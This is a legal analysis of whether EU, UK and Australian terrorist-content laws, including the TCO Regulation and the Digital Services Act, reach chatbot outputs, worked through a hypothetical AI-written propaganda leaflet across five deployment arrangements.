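# How online terrorist-content laws apply to generative AI providers and their outputs

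## What terrorist-content laws require and why chatbots are hard to place

Laws against terrorist content online require internet companies to remove or guard against material that incites, solicits, threatens or gives instructions for terrorist acts. Each law has its own definition, so the same item can count as terrorist content in one country and be lawful in another. Legislators wrote these laws with social networks, video sites and file-sharing services in mind, where one person uploads something and many others can find it.

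Generative AI services instead use a model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, images or sound, to compose something new in response to a user's request. The resulting text, image, audio or video is *generated output*. The company that offers the service to users, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or xAI with Grok, is the *provider*. A company that only publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so that anyone can run it, is a *model developer*. Often only the person who requested the output sees it.

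Timing explains some of the mismatch. European governments began in 2015 by working with hosting companies on a voluntary basis, and the EU adopted binding rules on terrorist content in April 2021. Its broader law on online services followed on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Britain's Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, but Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, finds that it mainly addresses pre-AI concerns.

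### Removal orders and systemic duties

These laws rely mainly on two tools. A *removal order* is a binding order from an authority to take down or block specified terrorist content. A *systemic duty* is a duty to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content across a whole service, whether or not anyone has flagged a particular item.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), or the TCO Regulation, an authority in any member state that decides an item is terrorist content can send the company hosting it a removal order with reasons and the item's exact web address. The company then has one hour to delete the item or block access to it throughout the EU. If the company has never had a removal order from that authority, it gets at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure first, except in emergencies. The company must keep a copy of what it removed for six months, in case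 of an appeal or a criminal investigation. Either the company or the user who posted the item can challenge the order in court. Systematic breaches can cost a company up to 4% of its turnover, according to the Council of the EU's *Addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online*.

All of these requirements assume that the content already exists at a web address an official can enter on a form, and that a user posted it and might want it restored.

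A systemic duty requires a company to study how people could use its service to spread illegal material, change the design or moderation accordingly, and account for the result to a regulator. A video site might find that its recommendation system steers new users toward extremist clips, and would then have to address the problem. A company can breach such a duty even if no authority ever identifies an illegal post, and the presence of some illegal posts on the service does not by itself prove a breach.

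Removal orders can also lead to a wider duty. Albus, in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, describes the TCO Regulation as the first EU instrument with binding rules for hosts on moderating illegal content, and those rules go beyond removal orders. When a national authority formally finds that a service is "exposed" to terrorist content, the service must take "specific measures" against it and report on them within three months, then yearly. The company chooses the measures, and the EU rules out any general obligation to monitor users or use automated tools. The regulation gives two or more final removal orders within 12 months as an example of grounds for this finding. So if authorities cannot address a removal order to a chatbot, the most obvious trigger for the wider duty is also missing.

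### The laws in question

The TCO Regulation has applied since June 2022. It covers *hosting services*, which store information supplied by a user at that user's request, to the extent that they make that information available to the public. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer such services in the EU.

The *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) is the European Union's general law on online intermediaries and covers illegal content of every kind. Its heaviest systemic duty applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has been in this group, as a search engine, since August 2026.

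The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 (OSA) puts systemic duties on search services and on "user-to-user" services, where people can share content with one another. These services must take proactive measures against "priority offences", which include terrorism (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). The regulator Ofcom enforces the duties.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, order the removal of individual items. Section 145 also lets the regulator set binding standards for parts of the industry, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard* notes that one such standard covers pro-terror material and, unusually, some services that deploy or distribute generative AI models.

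The United States has no comparable removal law. Its constitution protects much speech that European law treats as terrorist content, and a federal statute, Section 230, shields online services from most civil claims over what other people post.

### Intermediaries and authors

Someone who writes and hands out a leaflet calling for an attack is personally responsible for it. The law is usually more lenient with an *intermediary*, a company that only stores or carries the leaflet for someone else. A host did not choose the words, has probably not read them, and could not read everything that millions of users upload. If it were as responsible as an author for all of that material, its safest course would be to delete anything doubtful, including much that is lawful.

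Legislators have therefore given intermediaries a *liability exemption*, or safe harbour, which protects them from liability for other people's content if they meet set conditions. For a host under the DSA, the main condition is that it does not know about the illegal content, or acts quickly once it does. The DSA sets out these exemptions and its duties of care in separate chapters, so a service can owe a systemic duty even if it is not liable for any particular post.

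The exemption depends on someone other than the provider having supplied the content, which is doubtful with a chatbot. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that classifying a chatbot as a platform would have implied that a model's output is third-party material. It is hard to say who the third party would be, since the user supplies only a request and the provider's own system generates the text.

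The provider also has far more control over a chatbot's replies than a host has over its users' posts. Rei-Anderson mentions hidden settings, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), usage limits, and automatic moderation of both requests and replies. But nobody at the company chooses the words or reads them before they are sent, which makes the provider less like a newspaper or a pamphleteer. The replies are also unpredictable, and the same request may produce a different text tomorrow.

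The user also contributes to the text. Their share ranges from nearly all of it, when they paste in a finished leaflet and ask for the spelling to be fixed, to the idea and hardly any of the wording, when they type one line and get back a full page. Most requests probably fall somewhere in between, and a legal test that needs a single source for each text will be hard to apply to them.

The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) points out that chatbots talk with one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm harder for a regulator to find. A law meant to stop material from spreading is also harder to apply when the material has one reader.

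An intermediary has legal duties but is also exempt from some liability for other people's content. A provider that convinces a court it is not an intermediary may avoid removal orders and risk assessments, but it badly weakens any argument that its chatbot's output is someone else's content.

### Five arrangements

How a company sets up its chatbot can matter more to these laws than what the model is able to write. Five arrangements cover most of what people use:

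- A *standalone chatbot* answers one user from its model alone, without searching the live web or letting users share answers on the service. A tutoring app with no web access and no share button is an example.
- A *chatbot with web search* can look things up before it answers, as ChatGPT does when someone asks who is standing in a local election. ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, by a figure that Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite, and the software itself determines when to run one.
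- A *chatbot whose answers or user-made bots can be shared* has something of a social network about it. On Character.ai, a user can write a personality for a bot and open that bot to everyone else on the site. OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, are similar.
- A *bot that posts on a social platform* replies in public, in among the posts that people write. Grok does this on X.
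- A *downloadable model* runs on the user's own computer. Someone fetches the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, and after that no company stands between the request and the answer. The eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) has a name for such sites, "model distribution platform", where users can upload models as well.

These are ways of offering a model, and one product can fall under several of them. ChatGPT has web search and custom GPTs but often answers from the model alone, so different legal rules may apply to two consecutive replies in one conversation. Grok is both a feature of X and a separate app. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in 2026 over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, but it could not investigate the separate app in the same way, as the UK government acknowledges.

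### The leaflet

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet that praises a past attack and urges readers to carry out another, and the model writes it. Providers generally try to make their models refuse such requests, so the safeguard has failed here. The leaflet is a kind of text listed in the EU definition, since it glorifies one attack to advocate another.

The leaflet could have the same wording in all five arrangements, but they differ in who can read it and where a copy ends up.

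| Arrangement | Who can read the leaflet | Where a copy may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot | The user who asked | The provider's servers, if it saves chats |
| Chatbot with web search | The user who asked | The provider's servers, possibly with links to the web pages it drew on |
| Chatbot with shared answers or user-made bots | Anyone who can open the shared answer or use the bot | A page on the provider's service |
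| Bot that posts on a social platform | The platform's users | A public post |
| Downloadable model | The person running the model | That person's own computer |

User-made bots complicate the third row. If a user shares the finished leaflet, the service hosts one text at one address, much like an ordinary post. If the user instead publishes a bot with instructions to write such leaflets, the service hosts the instructions, and the bot generates a new leaflet for each visitor. An official who wanted the leaflets gone would have to target the bot.

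In any of the five arrangements, the user can also copy the text and post it on a social network, and the laws are easy to apply to that case. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) treats generated material that users share on a user-to-user service exactly like material a person wrote, and the EU's definition of a hosting service does not depend on how the user obtained the text. The dispute is about the period before the user shares the leaflet, when it exists only in the exchange with the model, and about bots that publish without a human posting the text. Each later section on a law covers how that law applies to the leaflet in each arrangement.

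### Five views

Lawyers, officials and campaigners have given broadly five answers to whether and how these laws apply to AI-generated output, and some hold more than one.

- Terrorist-content laws cover only what users publish, so a private answer stays outside them: this is the reading of lawyers who keep close to the statutory text, with Rei-Anderson taking much this line on the OSA and the law firm behind Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raising a similar doubt about bots that the provider itself controls.
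- A chatbot already counts as a search engine or a host, so existing duties apply to it: Lorente and Gardhouse argue this for the DSA, as do the contributors to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and the European Commission has accepted the search-engine half.
- Existing law leaves a gap that only new legislation can close: this is the position of the UK government, which took a power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and opened a consultation in December on how to use it.
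- The provider answers for generated text as its own, because no third party wrote it: some liability lawyers hold this, German judges have leaned toward it in disputes over Grok, and Stan's objection to the platform label points the same way.
- Extending these laws to chatbots would cost too much lawful speech and privacy: civil liberties groups make this case, often as a continuation of the complaints about free expression that Woodhouse records against the OSA as it stands.

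## The view that the EU regulation covers only what users publish

The argument that private chatbot answers fall outside the TCO Regulation depends mostly on the regulation's definitions. It applies to hosting services "insofar as they disseminate information to the public", and Article 2 defines both hosting and dissemination. A service that does not meet every part of these definitions is not covered, however dangerous the text on it may be.

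### The tests in Article 2

In the wording that the European Union adopted, a host stores information "provided by and at the request of a content provider". Article 2(2) defines a content provider as a user who has provided information that a host stores and disseminates to the public, so the term never means the AI company. The user only has to have provided the information, so somebody who uploads a pamphlet by a long-dead ideologue meets that requirement as much as somebody who uploads their own.

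Nearly every online service stores data as Recital 13 defines it, which is holding data in the memory of a physical or virtual server. But the user must also have requested the storage, and Recital 14 requires that request to be direct. This excludes a cloud company that rents servers to a video site and never deals with the person who uploaded the video. The regulation also excludes services that only transmit data or cache temporary copies of it.

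Dissemination to the public means making the information available, at the user's request, "to a potentially unlimited number of persons". Under recital 14, the material must be easily accessible to users in general without any further step by the person who posted it, whether or not anyone looks at it. A site or group that requires registration or admission counts as public only if it admits everyone automatically, without a person deciding whom to let in.

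Recital 14 also excludes email and private messaging. Albus points out that recitals only guide interpretation and that national courts and the EU's Court of Justice make the final decision on what unclear provisions mean. This weakens the exclusion only slightly, because the words about an unlimited number of persons are in Article 2(3), which is binding.

The last test is whether the provider has a substantial connection to the EU, and the large chatbots pass it easily. Under recitals 15 and 16, that connection can be something such as an office in the EU, a significant number of users in at least one member state, or signs that the company is targeting a national market, such as advertising in the local language or offering an app in the national app store. A website that people in Europe can open is not enough by itself, so the regulation might not cover a small model developer on another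 continent for this reason alone.

### Why a private answer falls outside

The leaflet from a standalone chatbot seems to fail these tests. The user typed one line and the provider's system produced the rest, so the user hardly provided the information. The user also asked the system to write a text, not to store one. If a copy stays in the chat history, that is a by-product of the conversation, and it would be a stretch to say that the service consists of storing things for people. Finally, only one person can read the leaflet, so it has hardly been disseminated to the public.

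The first two points are open to argument, but the third is very hard to overcome. One reader is not a potentially unlimited number of people on any ordinary interpretation, and a user who wanted the text for themselves never asked the provider to make it available to anyone else.

The rest of the regulation supports this reading. Article 1 describes the aim as dealing with the misuse of hosting services for dissemination to the public, and recital 4 presents the problem as one of third parties abusing those services to spread a message and recruit followers. The treatment of private messaging helps too. It would be odd if the legislators had left out a leaflet that one supporter emails to fifty others but had covered a leaflet that a machine shows to a single person. (The messaging exclusion does not literally apply to a chatbot, since a conversation with software is not interpersonal. It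 doesn't need to, if the public-dissemination test already keeps the conversation out.)

Recital 45 allows member states to make the regulation's penalties criminal, and courts are generally reluctant to extend the definitions in a penal rule to conduct that the words do not plainly describe.

### Replies that try to bring private answers in

One reply is that the prompt makes the user the content provider, since there would be no leaflet without the request and Article 2(2) does not require the user to be the author. This argument has some force when the user pastes in a finished leaflet and asks for a translation, because most of the substance comes from the user, but little when the user supplies a topic and gets back a page of text. Even in the translation case, it only addresses where the text came from, and not the fact that the translated leaflet has only one reader.

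Another argument draws on recital 13, under which the regulation applies whether or not the storage and dissemination are of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature". A provider therefore cannot avoid the regulation by arguing that it does much more than a passive host. The phrase echoes a test from the law on the liability exemption, under which a host that plays too active a part can lose its protection. The legislators evidently did not want companies to use the same argument to avoid removal orders. But the recital is about how a company stores and spreads material that a user has provided, so it does not make material from another source count as the user's.

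Article 2(3) concerns information that already exists and that somebody wants published. This counts against a more ambitious argument, that a chatbot's leaflet is in a sense available to an unlimited number of people because anyone can open the service and type the same request. The public has access only to the model's ability to write leaflets. Each person would get a separate text, possibly a quite different one, or a refusal, and no user asked for the others to have the leaflet.

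EU judges often consider a law's purpose when its text is unclear, but they can choose only among the meanings the text allows, and they would have to delete "to the public" to apply the regulation to a private chat. The purpose does offer a serious reason to change the law. Recital 5 describes terrorist content online as a catalyst for the radicalisation of individuals, and a chatbot that encouraged one lonely person for weeks might do more harm than a post that thousands scroll past.

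### When the user shares

The position changes when the user publishes something through the provider's service. Suppose the user presses a share button and the provider creates a page with its own address. The user has chosen a particular text and submitted it for publication, so it no longer matters much that a model wrote it, for the same reason that it doesn't matter who wrote the pamphlet. The provider stores the page at the user's direct request. The same applies when a user posts a picture to an image generator's public gallery.

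Whether a shared link is public depends on how the link works and how the user shares it. If the provider lists shared answers in a directory or feed, they are plainly accessible to users in general. An unlisted link is less clear. If the user sends it to one friend, nobody else can find the page unless the user takes a further step, which suggests that it is private. But once the user posts the link in an open channel, the page resembles a file on a file-sharing service, and recital 14 expressly includes those services where people use them to make files available to the public. The same page could therefore move into scope without the provider changing anything. A link that works only for colleagues whom an administrator has admitted would stay out of scope.

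User-made bots are harder to classify. A user who publishes a bot provides its name, description, opening message and standing instructions, and the service stores all of these at the user's request. If the opening message is the leaflet, the bot's page is an ordinary case of hosting. More often the incriminating part will be in the instructions, which the user provided but visitors may be unable to read. The model generates the leaflets that visitors do read, each for a single visitor, so the user never provided them.

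An authority could argue that the bot as a whole is the information and that the user has made it available to everyone. This reading is reasonable, and a court might accept it to avoid an obvious loophole. The court would still have to find that the bot is terrorist content, but instructions to a machine to write propaganda do not solicit any person to do anything, and they may contain no propaganda themselves.

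Covering shared pages does not bring the rest of the chatbot under the regulation. Where a company offers several services, recital 14 limits the regulation to those that meet the tests. A provider could therefore receive removal orders for its shared pages, and even have to take the "specific measures" that follow a formal finding of exposure, while its private conversations stayed outside the regulation. Those measures are also directed against dissemination to the public.

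### The leaflet in the five arrangements

| Arrangement | Did a user provide the leaflet? | Is it public at a user's request? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot | No, only the request | No | Outside |
| Chatbot with web search | No, only the request | No | Outside |
| Chatbot with shared answers or user-made bots | Shared answer: yes, by choosing to share it. Bot: no, only the bot's instructions | Shared answer: yes, if people can open it without someone's approval. Bot: the bot is public, but each leaflet has one reader | Shared answer: inside. Bot: unclear |
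| Bot that posts on a social platform | Depends on who runs the bot | The post is public | Inside if an outside user runs the bot, otherwise disputed |
| Downloadable model | No | No | Outside |

The result is the same when a chatbot uses web search and includes other people's material in its answer. If it finds a real leaflet on an extremist site and reproduces a passage, whoever provided that passage gave it to the site and made no request, direct or indirect, to the chatbot's provider. An authority can send its order to the company hosting the original page.

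ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA does not change this. Stan reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's retrieval function but not its conversational one. The TCO Regulation also has no category for search engines and applies only to hosting services that disseminate content to the public.

When a bot posts on a social platform, the platform stores the post and everybody can read it, so the only doubt is whether a user provided the text. If an unconnected company runs the bot through an ordinary account, that company is a user of the platform and has provided the post, even if no employee saw it first. Grok on X is different because the same corporate group is behind the bot and the platform. The relevant user could be the person who tagged Grok and asked for the leaflet, since the post appeared at that person's request. Another possible reading is that the group published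 its own text on its own site, so no user provided the post and the platform was not hosting it. Under this second reading, a platform would, strangely, face removal orders for a stranger's bot but not for its own. A court would have good reason to resist this reading, though the definitions do not rule it out. The dispute may stay theoretical for as long as platforms comply with orders.

When someone generates the leaflet with a downloaded model, no company holds a copy. The site that distributes the weights does meet the tests, since a user uploads the model and anyone can download it, but the site hosts only a file of numbers. Recital 11 lists text, images, sound recordings, videos and live transmissions as examples of terrorist material. Because the list is open-ended, an authority might try to include a model trained specifically to write propaganda, but the weights do not incite anyone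 until a person runs them. An authority could much more easily act against a collection of propaganda uploaded to the same site as training data.

### The types of terrorist content

Whether the regulation applies to a service is a separate matter from whether a text is terrorist content. The European Union lists five types of material in Article 2(7):

- incitement to terrorist offences, including indirect incitement by glorifying past acts, where the material creates a danger that someone may commit such an offence;
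- solicitation of a person or group to commit an offence or contribute to one;
- solicitation of a person or group to take part in the activities of a terrorist group;
- instruction in making or using weapons or hazardous substances, or in other methods, for the purpose of committing or contributing to an offence;
- threats to commit an offence.

The offences come from Directive (EU) 2017/541, the EU's criminal-law directive on terrorism. In the passage that Albus quotes, an act qualifies if it is intentional, is an offence under national law, may by its nature or context seriously damage a country or an international organisation, and has one of the aims the directive lists, such as seriously intimidating a population. An official who wants to remove a leaflet therefore has to connect it to an act that serious. A leaflet that calls for smashing shop windows during a march would probably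 not qualify. The directive sets minimum rules and relies on national offences, so some differences between countries remain, even though a removal order from one country takes effect in all of them.

The regulation defines terrorist content by reference to the directive's offences, but does not require that anyone has committed one. Recital 11 describes the definition as serving "preventative purposes", and the definition covers material that incites, solicits, instructs or threatens, without mentioning an author. Text written by a model can therefore meet the legal definition of terrorist content. The private leaflet may well meet it, but falls outside the regulation because so few people can see it.

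### Purpose and context without a human author

The lack of a human author is a bigger problem when an official has to judge a borderline text. A chemistry lesson and an attack manual can overlap, and under Article 2(7) instruction counts as terrorist content only if it is for the purpose of terrorism. To judge a human author's purpose, the official can look at who wrote the text and what else they have published. A model has no purpose of its own in the relevant sense, and the provider's purpose, to answer requests, is the same for every reply.

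That leaves the purpose of the user who requested the text, the purpose of whoever posts it, and the purpose a reader would infer from it. Recital 11 lists the nature and wording of the statements, their context, and their potential to lead to harm. These factors best fit the purpose a reader would infer from the text and the circumstances of its publication. An official can apply all of them without knowing who or what wrote the text. The leaflet is easy to classify under this approach because it openly urges an attack.

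A neutrally worded technical answer is harder to assess. If the user shares the whole conversation, the request may reveal the plan, but if the user copies out only the answer, the official has to rely on where it was posted and what the poster wrote around it.

Under recital 11, the fact that a person or group on the EU's terrorism sanctions list produced the material, or that someone disseminates it on their behalf, should weigh heavily in the assessment. This factor will work less well for generated text. A model's imitation of a listed group's style does not come from the group, so it would meet this factor only if the group or someone acting for it circulated the text. A convincing forgery by someone with no link to the group would have to be judged on its wording and likely effect.

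Threats raise a different problem, because a model cannot carry out an attack. A threatening letter in a private chat is a draft until a person sends or posts it. The sender's conduct then supplies whatever the text lacked to count as a threat.

### The exception for education, journalism, art and research

Article 1(3) exempts material disseminated to the public for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. It also covers polemic and controversial views expressed in public debate. An assessment must establish the "true purpose of that dissemination".

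The exception therefore applies to the act of publishing. A teacher who had a chatbot write a sample recruitment leaflet and shared it with notes on its techniques could fall within the exception, but a supporter who shared the same leaflet as a call to action would not. The exception works about as well for chatbot answers that users share as it does for human writing, because in both cases an official can examine a person's purpose. Journalism may be the clearest case. A newspaper that prints part of the leaflet to show that a chatbot's safeguards failed has editorial responsibility for the page, and under recital 12 any removal decision should take journalistic standards into account.

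The regulation is hard to apply to user-made bots. Someone who publishes a bot that imitates a historical extremist for a history class has an educational purpose, but a visitor may use it to get slogans for a march. The regulation contains no guidance on whether the publisher's or the visitor's purpose counts.

A private answer involves no act of publishing to assess. This causes no problem at present because the regulation does not apply to private answers. If legislators extended it to them and left the exception unchanged, the provider would have to judge purpose when the user makes the request, often from a single sentence that either a researcher or a supporter could have typed. The provider could ask the user for a reason but could not check the reply. A host deciding about a published post can at least look at the account, the caption and the audience.

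### The 2026 evaluation and a possible revision

In *ProtectEU* (2026), its counter-terrorism programme of 26 February (COM(2026) 101), the European Commission promised to finish evaluating the regulation by the end of the year. Based on that evaluation, it would "explore" a revision to strengthen the regulation and simplify it where possible, while preserving safeguards for fundamental rights.

The programme mentions generative AI as a tool that people abuse to create instruction manuals for attacks, but its passage on revising the regulation contains no plan to cover chatbots. The European Commission instead relies on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to deal with chatbots that radicalise their users. It cites the ban on systems that manipulate people, including into committing terrorist offences, and the duty on providers of large models to assess and reduce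 the risk of harmful manipulation. These rules may help the lonely user whom a chatbot encourages for weeks. They do little about the leaflet, because a user who chooses to ask for one has not been manipulated.

InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) lists the evaluation as COM(2026) 643, dated 26 November, while The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted it on 30 November. Either way, it was more than two years late under recital 49, which called for an evaluation within three years of the regulation's entry into force in 2021.

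The Commission found the rules effective in curbing terrorism and extremism online, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026). Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders and almost 190,000 referrals (requests for voluntary removal) between July 2023 and October 2026. In data up to April 2025, hosts removed the content in 92% of the cases with an order. In its February programme, the Commission counted 2,032 orders up to December 2025. If the two counts start at the same point, about 40% of the orders date from the first ten months of 2026.

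These totals do not show how much of the material was machine-generated. Neither The Brussels Times nor Al Bayan mentions AI or a proposal to revise the law, but both reports are short, so these omissions are weak evidence of what a full Commission evaluation contains.

The Commission had the question of scope examined beforehand. For the study behind the evaluation, ICCT carried out a case study on the definition of a hosting service, to separate the companies that fall under the regulation from those that do not (*Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784 addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online*). The study covered June 2022 to the end of 2024, so its evidence was almost two years old when the evaluation came out.

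Extending the regulation to private answers would need new legislation. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, notes that Article 23 provides for the Commission to attach legislative proposals to the evaluation where appropriate. Under recital 47, the Commission can by itself only amend the forms for removal orders and add technical requirements for sending them. Changing the definitions in Article 2 would take an act of the Parliament and the Council.

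Amending the regulation to cover generated output would be awkward. Deleting the words "to the public" would extend it to private cloud folders, which legislators deliberately excluded, and would weaken the main ground for excluding private messages. A separate rule for generated output would avoid this, but its drafters would have to decide whose request counts, whose purpose counts, and who has the right to object when the text is removed. The current regulation answers these questions by reference to the user who posts the content.

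## The view that a chatbot is already a search engine or a host

Some duties in the DSA apply to services that publish nothing for their users. Google Search, for example, must assess the risk that it spreads illegal content, even though other people write the pages in its results. Supporters of a functional reading of the DSA focus more on what a service does for people than on its technology. They argue that a chatbot that answers questions with information from across the web serves the same function as a search engine and so already has the same duties.

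The European Commission accepted much of this on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is less clear whether the designation covers text that ChatGPT writes without searching, such as the leaflet.

### The categories in Article 3

The DSA regulates intermediary services, and Article 3 lists three types. A mere conduit transmits data, as an internet access company does. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores information that a user provides and asks it to store. The TCO Regulation defines hosting in much the same way.

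An *online platform* is a hosting service that also disseminates the stored information to the public at the user's request. "Dissemination to the public" has the same meaning as in the TCO Regulation. A service is not an online platform if dissemination is only a minor, ancillary feature that cannot be used without the main service for technical reasons. The recitals give the comments section of an online newspaper as an example.

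An *online search engine* is an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Article 3 does not specify which of the three types of intermediary service a search engine belongs to. The classification matters because only hosting services must accept and decide on reports of illegal content from the public.

The definition of illegal content covers any information that breaks EU law, or national law compatible with EU law. Like the definition of terrorist content, it does not mention an author.

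### The hybrid argument

Lorente and Gardhouse of The Future Society, a policy organisation, set out a detailed version of the functional reading in February 2026. They describe ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, and argue that OpenAI should assess the risks of both.

Lorente and Gardhouse first try to show that search engines are hosting services. They argue that the three types of service in Article 3 look exhaustive, so a search engine must be one of them, and that it does more than transmit data or keep brief copies. It stores queries to personalise and improve its results, and users implicitly request this storage by using it. They also rely on the drafting history. The Council of the EU wanted to list search engines separately and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final text left this out.

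That history is weak support, since legislators may drop a clause because they cannot agree on it. Recital 29 leaves the type of each service to a case-by-case assessment of its technical functions, and Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that scholars have reached no consensus. Their argument also has the awkward result of making a search engine the host of its users' queries, when people usually complain about the results.

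On this view, ChatGPT is fairly easy to classify as a search engine when it uses web search. It looks for relevant pages, partly through outside search companies, and summarises them with links. Some websites opt out, but the words "in principle" in the legal definition of a search engine allow for gaps, and even Google indexes only a fraction of the web. Google and Bing now show generated summaries too.

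The AI Act supports this part of the argument. Under Recital 119, the DSA should be interpreted in a technology-neutral way, and an AI system can provide a search engine "to the extent that" a chatbot searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single output.

Without search, ChatGPT answers from patterns stored in the model's weights during training. Lorente and Gardhouse think the difference between answering with and without search matters less than it appears to, because much of the internet went into the training data and people ask the same sorts of questions either way. They cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that large models answer many factual queries through fairly simple internal operations that resemble looking something up.

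### Objections to the search-engine label

A model holds no index, the structured record of web pages that a search engine consults. The DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users refers to people who see "indexed" information. Lorente and Gardhouse correctly reply that the definition of a search engine does not contain the word, but the definition does require a search of websites. A model working from its weights does not search websites, cannot find a page published yesterday, and usually cannot trace a sentence to its source. Recital 119 also counts against their view, because its phrase "to the extent that" covers a chatbot only so far as it searches.

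The leaflet is an even harder case for this view than a factual question. A user who asks for new propaganda wants something that does not yet exist, so comparing the chatbot to a search engine explains little.

Lorente and Gardhouse make a better argument on practical grounds. Because ChatGPT itself determines when to search, a strict division between search and other replies would switch the duties on and off within one conversation. This is a good reason for a regulator to examine the whole product, but it does not make every reply a search result.

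Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, takes a narrower view of search. In comments reported in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), Barata doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the three types of intermediary and wanted to separate tools that assist a search from those that deliver "elaborated answers, even if originally based on search". This distinction would exclude from search many of the replies that Lorente and Gardhouse consider easy cases, and it is hard to reconcile with a definition that accepts results in any format.

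Verfassungsblog points out that the Commission took a functional approach when it fined X in December 2025. But that decision concerned the meaning of "provider", and as of February 2026 no court had decided how the definition of a search engine applies to generative AI.

### Prompts, shared answers and custom GPTs

Hacker and colleagues (2023), whom Lorente and Gardhouse quote, object to classing a chatbot as a host because users hardly provide the text a model writes. The same objection arises under the TCO Regulation. Lorente and Gardhouse concede the point for generated output but rely on the prompts, which users do write and which OpenAI stores so that people can return to a conversation. In their view, users implicitly ask for that storage too.

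Lorente and Gardhouse accept, though, that stored prompts are not published content. At most, the prompts make ChatGPT a host rather than a platform. In the leaflet example, OpenAI would host the one-line request, but the incriminating page of text would remain outside the definition.

Shared answers come closer to dissemination to the public, but Lorente and Gardhouse think that ChatGPT's shared links still fall short of it because no directory or feed lists them. They may be too cautious about a link that a user has posted in an open channel, for the same reason as under the TCO Regulation.

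Public custom GPTs are the strongest example of a platform feature, since any registered user can open one. OpenAI could reply that they are an ancillary feature because they do not work without ChatGPT. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes a catalogue of custom GPTs with a popularity leaderboard, which makes the feature look more than minor. The letter also describes a complaints procedure under Article 20 of the Act, which applies only to platforms. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how many Europeans use custom GPTs, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would pass the threshold for a very large platform.

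### What the Commission designated

ChatGPT had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, according to the Commission's supervision page, as reported in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI supplied that figure, which covers only people who use search. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a later count of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

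News reports differ on what the designation covers. Stan follows a Politico report in reading it narrowly, and thinks that a discussion with ChatGPT about whom to vote for may fall outside the DSA. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* leaves open whether the law will apply only to the search features or to the whole service.

The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, names ChatGPT without listing any functions as covered or excluded. The Commission describes a system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". It appears to mean a hybrid of conversation and search. It does not call ChatGPT a platform, so it has not adopted all of Lorente and Gardhouse's argument.

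Naming the whole product does not prove that the designation covers every function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare the decision with the one on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. They also think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of the service's "related systems". A designated company must assess risks from these systems as well as from the service itself, and in its announcement the Commission claims investigative powers over "any related system" where applicable.

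The AI Act strengthens that case a little. Under *Recital 118*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a model embedded in a designated search engine comes under the DSA's risk-management rules. If the same model writes ChatGPT's search summaries and its other replies, training it to refuse the leaflet would affect both. OpenAI might still try to limit its assessment to conversations that involve a search, which would often exclude requests for a leaflet.

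Accounts also differ on when the additional duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), a same-day summary of the statement, gives the end of November, while PPC Land gives the end of December. A later copy of the Commission's announcement allows four months, "i.e. by January 2027". The Commission seems to have corrected its text, since PPC Land describes a version that put Reddit under the Irish regulator, while the later copy names the Dutch one. Four months from 31 August runs to the end of December, so January 2027 is the date to use. The additional duties had therefore not begun in early December 2026, although the DSA's general rules for search engines already applied to ChatGPT.

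### What designation brings for terrorist content

The main new duty for OpenAI, under Article 34, is to identify and assess systemic risks from ChatGPT's design, functioning and use. It will have to do this at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) is therefore misleading when it gives removing illegal content as an example of the new rules.

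One category of risk is the dissemination of illegal content through the service. Article 34 refers to "dissemination" rather than "dissemination to the public", the phrase that Article 3 defines, so the word may cover an answer to one person, although OpenAI could argue that it does not. Another category, public security, does not depend on how many people read a text. A chatbot that wrote attack instructions for one determined user could therefore present such a risk.

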